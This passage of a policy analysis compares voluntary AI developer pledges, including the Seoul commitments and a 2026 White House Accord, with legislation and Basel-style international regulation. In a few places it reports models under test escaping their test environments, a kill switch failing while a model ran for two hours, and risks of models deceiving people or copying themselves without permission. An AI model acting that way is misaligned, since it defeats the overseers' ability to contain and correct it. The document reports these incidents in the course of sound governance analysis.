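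It is harder to say how much of the common text came from Seoul. Every subject in SB 53 except responding to safety incidents, nine of the ten, has some counterpart in the commitments. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before the summit, and California's legislators credited the developers' own practice. The commitments probably helped by turning the practice of three companies into a promise by twenty, which made it easier for a legislator to present a mandatory framework as a modest step. The commitments had less influence on the European and Korean laws. The EU had settled its statute before the companies signed, and although its Code closely resembles the Seoul text on thresholds and stopping, the drafters could have taken both ideas from the same company frameworks.

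## Do voluntary pledges bring legislation closer or hold it off?

Sixteen months after AI developers made safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, California turned part of those commitments into law. Several people who welcomed the commitments had hoped they would lead to legislation. But companies in other industries have used voluntary promises to avoid legislation, and economists have worked out when this should succeed.

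### Pledges as groundwork for law

In the UK government's press release on the commitments, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said agreement among the major companies on basic standards "helps lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards, help the public judge companies and support informed policy. Yoshua Bengio thought other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany the commitments.

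There is a good argument that voluntary pledges bring legislation closer. Legislators who want to regulate a new technology have to describe conduct that few of them understand. If companies have already written safety frameworks, legislators can borrow the wording and be fairly sure that engineers can work with it. Under paragraph VI of the Seoul text, companies also assign staff and resources to safety, so they would already have people who know how to comply with a new law. The frameworks are also evidence of what companies can do and which ones have done little. California's legislators drew on such evidence in SB 53.

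A pledge can also reduce opposition to a law. A company that already pays for safety testing loses little if testing becomes compulsory, and may gain if a rival that tests less has to pay for the same tests.

Hendrycks was advising a signatory, and government press releases tend to include optimistic predictions. American state laws have since borne out part of what he and Garfinkel expected. But ready-made wording is useful only if enough people still want a law after companies have made voluntary pledges.

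### How firms can pre-empt a law

An official of the American home appliance manufacturers' association once argued that the only way for his industry to avoid regulation was "to move faster than the government". In 1995 the Wall Street Journal reported that six of the biggest securities firms had agreed to tighten their controls on selling derivatives to try to head off legal restrictions. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett quote both examples in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998, published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000) and model when the tactic works. They call it pre-emption, meaning that firms remove the demand for a law. This differs from the legal sense of the word, in which a federal law overrides a state law.

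The model is about pollution and has three stages:

1. Firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and cannot go back on the decision.
2. Consumers see the cuts and decide whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning is expensive, because they have to learn about the problem, organise and lobby. If they go ahead, the firms lobby against them and the government decides how much more the firms must cut.
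3. Firms make and sell their products under whatever limits now apply.

Suppose a campaign for stricter limits would lead to cuts worth $100 million to the public but cost the public $25 million, for a net gain of $75 million. If firms voluntarily make cuts worth $80 million, the public is better off not campaigning, and the firms avoid both the stricter limits and the cost of lobbying. If the campaign cost only $10 million, the net gain would be $90 million, so the firms would have to offer at least that much to prevent it.

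Firms do more voluntarily as campaigning for a law gets cheaper, but only up to a point. If campaigning is so expensive that nobody would try it, firms have no reason to do anything. If it is very cheap, satisfying the public may cost firms more than fighting the campaign. Firms can pre-empt a law in more situations if they agree on a common level of cuts, because otherwise each is tempted to leave the effort to the others.

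The public does not necessarily lose from this. The firms cannot undo their cuts, so a later campaign would build on them and end with less pollution than a campaign against firms that had done nothing. If people still prefer not to campaign, they must be better off than if the firms had never acted. This result holds if lobbying by one side doesn't much change how well the other side's lobbying works. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that antitrust law should let firms coordinate on voluntary cuts, and they warn that governments could do harm by subsidising consumer campaigns, since firms might then give up on voluntary action. But they do not claim the outcome is ideal. Campaigns tend to produce weaker rules than would be best for society, partly because each consumer leaves the work to others, and voluntary cuts can be weaker still.

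Economists studied 17 toxic chemicals whose release the government did not limit. American factories released 40% less of them in 1992 than in 1987. Releases were lower, relative to industrial output, in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which the economists treat as a sign that regulation was more likely. This supports the claim that firms act when they feel threatened. The study does not test whether the firms' action stopped any state from passing a law, which matters most for the question of whether pledges hold off legislation.

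The model's reassuring conclusion is also hard to apply to AI because it assumes that firms cannot withdraw their promises and that the public can see what firms have done. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and outsiders can see very little of what AI developers do about security or internal testing. A developer could therefore make a promise and weaken it once demand for a law faded, leaving the public with neither the law nor the original promise.

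### Do people want less law after a pledge?

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments in which voters, environmental activists and government officials learned about firms' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less keen on stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. A 2017 version of the paper reported the effect only for programmes that nearly all companies joined.

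A later attempt to repeat the result, *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), found no effect in its full sample, even though it tested the most favourable case, in which a whole industry acts. Among participants who passed a check on whether the experiment had registered with them, support for regulation fell by less than two points out of 100. The paper concluded that voluntary action is unlikely to change the general public's views much. That leaves open how voluntary action affects activists and officials, who have far more influence over whether a bill passes.

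AI pledges do not cover the whole industry either. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so voters probably have little reason to think the companies have solved the problem among themselves. But an official who already dislikes regulation may be easier to persuade, because he can cite a signed pledge as a reason not to legislate.

### What the chemical industry's pledge achieved

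If a pledge does hold off a law, the public needs to know what it gets instead. The best evidence comes from Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry's trade association started in 1989. In the preceding decade, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had been falling from 30% towards 14%, and an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people.

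King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes Responsible Care, the US chemical industry association's programme. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies which procedures to have but not how far to reduce pollution, so each company set its own targets, as AI developers do under the Seoul text. Companies graded their own progress every year, and the chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so for failing to meet the programme's requirements.

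King and Lenox followed about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions figures that federal law requires factories to report. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is and compared factories with others of similar size making similar products. Firms were more likely to belong to the programme if they were large, well known, or polluted more than others in their line of business. King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme had made members improve faster.

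In one of King and Lenox's statistical models, members improved more slowly than non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this model did not correct for the kind of firm that chose to join. If dirty firms join because they find it hard to clean up, members will look bad whatever the programme does. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant.

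Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve this problem with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join but would not directly reduce pollution at its Louisiana plant. They found that membership did not reduce pollution relative to a plant's size. In several versions of the analysis, it raised toxic air pollution by 7% to 9%, which would cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress.

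The association then made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had, on average, no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected. The emissions result is more worrying for anyone who hopes that auditors will make AI pledges work. One likely explanation is that the codes prescribed procedures, and an auditor can certify that a plant follows them even if it pollutes as much as before.

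None of these studies shows that Responsible Care prevented a law. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention another researcher who read once-confidential industry documents and concluded that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation, but that is evidence only of the industry's motive. Outsiders could measure the programme's failure only because a 1986 law had forced companies to report their emissions. AI developers do not have to publish anything as easy to compare.

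### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a chance to see whether voluntary pledges bring legislation closer or hold it off. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for artificial intelligence.

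According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls** to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or otherwise getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
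2. **An internal team** to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** to assess whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board** to oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The wording about hacking reflects recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments.

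The Accord is more specific than the Seoul text about who should check a company's work, but none of its four layers involves setting a threshold or withholding a dangerous model. Business Standard notes that it also doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Until they have some, each auditor may check different controls against a different idea of what is adequate.

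The signatories acknowledged that it may make sense over time to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and committed to them regardless. Crowell & Moring takes this to mean that the Accord does not support legislation now. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

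Some of the pressure for rules now comes from people who would do the audits. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commercial auditor argues that the Accord needs rules for auditors, because a credible market protects the public and keeps careless firms from undercutting careful ones. He would benefit from such rules, but so would a developer that wanted others to trust its audit.

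### Why would a signatory also ask for a law?

OpenAI asked for legislation before it signed. According to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, it published a blueprint on 2 June for a federal framework that would codify recent and pending state laws, an approach it called "reverse federalism". The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, which shares much with both the state laws and the Accord, were circulating a draft federal AI bill at about the same time.

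If companies wanted the Accord only as a substitute for law, it would be odd for them to support a federal law. But a company may do so because it thinks the rules are necessary, because it wants them to apply to its competitors, or because it prefers one moderate federal law to several state laws that could get stricter. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* reports that the White House also warned, in a December 2025 executive order, that a patchwork of state laws would be costly and slow innovation. Support for a bill is therefore better evidence that a company wants to be regulated if the company also supports the parts that would burden it, such as a licensed verifier with continuous access.

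Antitrust law gives companies another reason to want legislation. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination on the pace of AI development, and Crowell & Moring thinks the Accord's regular meetings on standards may raise similar concerns. Trade associations have long faced this problem, and King and Lenox give it as one reason the chemical industry's association had little power over its members. If developers cannot agree to punish a member that cheats, or to slow down together, without legal risk, their joint promises will probably stay weak. A statute could impose the same duties on all of them without an agreement between competitors.

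### What should happen next?

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials met the signatories on 3 December and set deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day to review compliance, a softer promise than the others. The president's Super Intelligence Force has 120 days from 4 October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around 1 February, about a month after the new Congress convenes.

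| Event | If the Accord prepares the way for law | If it takes the place of law |
|---|---|---|
| Companies hire auditors, by 31 December | They name the auditors and explain what the auditors will examine | They announce that they have complied and disclose little else |
| Minimum standards, by 31 January | The companies publish common standards precise enough to copy into a bill | Each company keeps its own standards private |
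| Super Intelligence Force's report, around 1 February | The officials recommend writing some of the four layers into law | They cite the Accord as proof that self-policing works |
| Lobbying over a federal bill in 2027 | Signatories support compulsory audits, including for companies that never signed | Signatories argue that the Accord already covers audits, or support a federal law mainly because it overrides state laws |

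Meeting the deadlines would not show much about whether the Accord brings legislation closer or holds it off. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, firms that want to head off a law do improve their conduct, because an empty promise would not satisfy anyone who could see that it was empty. The absence of a federal law in 2027 would also be weak evidence that the Accord had prevented one, since Trump opposed new AI rules before the companies signed. The companies' statements to Congress about audits should be better evidence, particularly if they oppose legal requirements to do what they have already promised.

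The Accord is probably more likely to become state law than federal law. State bills don't need the president's signature, and Illinois law already requires outside audits starting in 2028. A legislator in another state could copy the Accord's provisions for an internal team and a board committee, which six of the largest AI companies have signed. If those companies opposed the bill, they would have to explain why a promise they call binding should not be legally enforceable.

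## Should AI standards be addressed to regulators instead of companies?

The Seoul commitments and the White House Accord are promises that developers made about their own conduct. Governments could instead promise one another to regulate developers, as bank supervisors in Basel do with banks. Governments took a small step in that direction at Seoul, the day after the companies' announcement, and several people have since proposed going further.

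### The case for signing companies

Companies can sign commitments quickly. The first sixteen agreed to the Seoul commitments about six months after the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park. By contrast, the Basel Committee agreed the last part of Basel III in 2017, and American regulators have still not issued the final rule for banks. Company pledges also need no legislation, which is an advantage in Britain, where the government has not yet introduced the AI bill it promised in 2024.

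Developers know far more about their models than officials do, and even they disagree about the danger. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in October that there was "no complete consensus" among scientists in the field about what the risks are or how big they are, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). He wants a framework that can adapt quickly, because he thinks regulation would struggle to keep up. A company can revise its safety framework faster than a legislature can amend a law, though Anthropic used that freedom to drop its promise to pause.

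Pledges can also reach companies whose governments stay out of related agreements. Chinese officials took part in the ministers' discussions at the Seoul summit, but MLex (2024) reported that China was not part of the agreements. China signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 and the Paris summit's statement in 2025, but both were general texts. Of the six countries where the Seoul signatories have their headquarters, China was the only one whose government did not join the ministers' statement on severe risks. The Chinese developer Zhipu signed the company commitments anyway, and MiniMax and 01.ai followed nine months later.

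The signatures of the three Chinese companies have achieved little so far, because none of the companies is known to have published a safety framework. Addressing standards to regulators would not necessarily exclude China either, since two Chinese authorities sit on the Basel Committee.

The argument now works better for the United States. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration for governments and companies to sign together. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI did not, although all four had joined the White House Accord six weeks earlier. So when a government is reluctant to sign, other governments can still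 seek commitments from its companies, but only the willing ones will sign.

### The case for going through regulators

A law applies to companies that would never sign a pledge. DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed out of the Seoul commitments but have to obey Chinese rules at home and EU rules if they offer their models in Europe. A rule that binds every competitor also removes much of the fear of pausing alone, which was Anthropic's reason for abandoning its promise.

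*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of AI rules, leaves out voluntary industry commitments because "the issuer holds no governance mandate". The Basel banking standards differ because the officials who agree on them do have such a mandate in their own countries.

A law also outlasts the executives who supported it. Hassabis was Google DeepMind's chief executive in July 2026 and its chair by October. There is no sign that this weakened the company's safety policy, but a promise that depends on one person's convictions is less secure when that person changes jobs. Governments change too. The United States joined the ministers' statement at Seoul under President Biden and stayed out of the Paris Call under President Trump. A domestic rule survives an election unless somebody repeals it, but an international promise to write that rule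 may not. Standards addressed to regulators therefore become durable only once countries write them into domestic law.

Regulation also avoids an antitrust problem. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and that people could see them as "moat digging", according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He worried that the leading companies would entrench their position. If a regulator sets the standard after public consultation, rivals don't need a private agreement, though they can still lobby for rules that suit them, as banks do.

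Finally, states can review each other. An official who reads another country's banking law learns nothing that would help a competitor. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has proposed that rival developers test one another's models before release, but a company that tests a rival's model could learn its secrets and would gain from delaying its release.

### Which parts of a Basel exist for AI?

An arrangement like Basel needs national authorities that can give developers orders, a standing committee where they meet, a common standard, and reviews of whether members have adopted it.

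| Part | Banking | Frontier AI, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities with power over firms | All members of the Basel Committee | Some in the EU, South Korea, China and a few American states; no US federal law and no British one |
| Standing committee | The Basel Committee | A network of AI safety institutes, few of which can make rules |
| Common standard | The Basel standards | None |
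| Review of members | Assessments by other members | None |

The European Commission is the closest equivalent to a bank supervisor for AI. Its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said in Dublin that it stood ready to "take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the AI Act. The lack of an equivalent matters most in the United States, because more than half of the Seoul signatories are American. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, but it used export controls, which Congress did not design for judging whether a model is safe. American officials would have no obvious power to implement an international committee's standard, even if they promised to do so.

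### The network of AI safety institutes

The institutes' network goes back to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU, but not China, agreed on it at the AI Seoul Summit, the day the companies' commitments were announced. The next day, ministers planned for the institutes to share good practice and test data "as appropriate" and to work together on testing guidelines. In the summit's declaration (2024), the leaders also mentioned "supervisory bodies" among the institutions whose cooperation they wanted to encourage. A network of regulators would have fitted their plan, but governments mostly built testing bodies.

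Most of the AI safety institutes cannot make rules, so they could not turn a standard into binding requirements. The British institute, for example, tests models with companies' permission, so it could commit only to improving its tests. The institutes have not promised to adopt a common standard, and nobody reviews them.

Their work on testing still matters for any future standard. Banks can report quite different capital ratios under the same Basel rules. Similarly, two AI regulators with the same limit on dangerous capabilities could reach different results if they measured those capabilities differently. The signatories of the Paris Call want the network to help make test methods and results "more comparable", and they agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format.

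The network is also young. Central bank governors set up the Basel Committee in 1974, but it agreed its first capital standard only in 1988 and began reviewing members' rules only in 2012. By that measure the institutes are doing well, but a developer may release several generations of models while they catch up.

### What the ministers promised about thresholds

In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU gave two examples of severe risk. A model might help people outside governments make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without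 safeguards.

The UK government presented this as the counterpart of the companies' promises. Its technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release models, and that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". The ministers themselves stated only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit of February 2025. They came nearest to promising legislation when they recognised their role in establishing frameworks for managing the risks in their own countries, but they gave no date.

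No joint proposal appears to have followed. The Paris summit's statement contained no thresholds, and Stanciuc reports that the Paris Call of November 2026 has no shared risk limits either. The governments therefore did worse than the companies, twelve of which had published frameworks within weeks of the same deadline. Several governments had reasons not to press for limits. The American and British governments did not sign the summit's statement, and officials would have found it hard to choose a numerical limit when Anthropic's own scientists could not say whether its models had crossed a threshold.

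### Can governments and companies sign the same text?

One sentence of the Paris Call comes closer to Basel than anything the companies signed at Seoul. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, and accept those authorities' oversight. Taken literally, this means regulators choose the standard and companies follow it.

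Standards addressed to regulators need authorities to receive them, and these are hard to find. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments but was still open to new signatories, and the Dutch page lists nine. Of the nine, only Canada and France are home to developers that signed at Seoul (Cohere and Mistral). OpenAI has promised to comply with standards that no US federal authority has set.

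The developers' specific promises are loosely worded. They will support tests by independent evaluators "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company may be able to carry on as before. They will build ways to shut down models "within their control", which excludes copies of open models that other people have downloaded. Shutdown mechanisms can also fail, and Fladgate describes an incident on 20 September in which an automated kill switch did not work and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it.

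The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power, and the French announcement gave neither a timetable nor sanctions, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, which is sensible diplomacy but makes a common standard harder to reach. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to make AI a priority when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 may be the more promising route, because the United States and China are both members and it has already prompted new international rules for the largest banks.

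### Four proposals for a stronger system

Each proposal would fill a different gap. The table shows who each one is addressed to, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a government or company that fell short.

| Proposal | Addressee | Checker | Sanction | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of jurisdictions (Trager and colleagues, 2023) | Governments | A new International AI Organization | Lost trade in AI products and chips | Research proposal |
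| Standards body (Hassabis, July 2026) | Developers | A body that developers fund, with a mostly independent board | None at first; later, exclusion from the US market | Three developers are planning a version without government oversight |
| Federal agency (Amodei, June 2026) | Developers | The agency | The agency blocks the model | No such agency |
| UN-backed institution (22 leaders, September 2026) | Companies and governments | Independent evaluators, and perhaps the institution | None specified | Open for endorsement; UN members have not created it |

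#### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. A few states would first agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian AI. The organisation would check whether each country had rules that met those standards and enforced them. Members would ban imports of goods containing AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. This would give exporters in uncertified countries a reason to ask their governments for regulation.

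The proposal borrows from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries with weak controls, so that banks elsewhere treat business from those countries with more suspicion. It would add a consequence for non-compliance, which the Basel standards lack. When the Basel Committee graded the EU's capital rules materially non-compliant, European banks kept their access to foreign markets.

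The main objection is that the country most likely to fail to meet the standards would be the United States, which has no federal law on frontier AI. Other members would have to ban a large share of American products or make an exception that ruined the scheme. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which goods contain AI. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the proposal by Trager, Kreps and Harack, answers part of this by suggesting that "even a very partial international consensus" among a few major players could be enough to start with, since the trade rules would draw others in. That seems plausible if the United States is one of the founders, because it already controls exports of the most advanced AI chips. Without the United States, the founders would probably hurt themselves more than anyone else.

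#### A Wall Street-style regulator

Hassabis modelled his proposed standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers under government oversight and is funded by them. According to TechCentral, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, any model, American or foreign, would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would test models for deception and for whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

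The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea. The White House had drafted an order for a joint body, but work on it stopped after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected publicly, according to 李 (2026) in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The three now plan to start a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which had not independently verified the report. OpenAI has confirmed that the companies are working on a standards body, but it does not appear to have launched yet.

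The authority would specify how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made, which could be valuable because nobody now has the job of deciding what the Seoul text requires. It would also set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. But the companies have not said how they would enforce any of this, and Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments.

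Tom Wheeler, the former telecommunications regulator, warned that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems while giving governments cover". Hassabis could fairly reply that he had proposed government backing, an independent majority on the board and, eventually, compulsory tests. The objection is much stronger against the version the companies are now building. FINRA can punish brokers because American law generally requires those who deal with the public to join, and because FINRA can expel them. A body that developers can ignore or leave would have little more power over them than Responsible Care had over chemical companies.

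Hassabis also did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. The threat of losing the US market would sway a company that sells there, but not one that publishes its model weights for anyone to download.

#### An aviation-style agency

Amodei argued in June for a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether an aircraft design may fly. His is the only one of the four proposals that would give the United States a regulator comparable to a bank supervisor. An international committee of AI regulators would be hard to take seriously without an American member of this kind. The White House has shown little interest. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines.

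An agency might not know enough to regulate AI developers. Researchers are still working out how to test models for dangerous abilities, so officials would depend on the developers' own experts. The FAA, which has the same problem, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work. Congressional investigators partly blamed that practice for the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, a model whose two crashes killed 346 people.

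Another fear is that an administration would use such an agency against companies it disliked. But the government can already do this, as Anthropic discovered in June. A statute with published tests and a right of appeal would restrain officials as well as developers. Some of the industry seems to have accepted the need for law. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called resistance to regulation an "allergy" that the industry needed to get over, according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind's Hassabis calls AI hacks 'early warning shots'* (2026).

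#### A UN-backed institution

Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026, with the backing of 22 leaders representing 21 countries and the European Commission. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. It asks governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. UN secretary-general António Guterres welcomed the idea.

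Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and that the leaders did not say what the thresholds would be. In effect, they left others to set the thresholds, a task ministers had taken on at Seoul. The United States and China, home to fourteen of the twenty Seoul signatories, did not join. Britain and France did not either, though both have since signed the Paris Call, which cites the leaders' statement as part of its groundwork.

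Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison weakens the objection that an institution without powers is pointless. The agency opened in 1957, but the treaty that obliges most countries to accept its inspections came into force in 1970. An AI institution could likewise start with expertise and add inspectors later, if enough governments wanted them.

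When the nuclear agency finds that a country has broken its obligations, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a response. A UN institution for AI with the same arrangement could embarrass either country but not punish it without its consent. Much would therefore depend on what the two countries are willing to agree. On 20 September, the day before the leaders published their call, senior American and Chinese officials pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.
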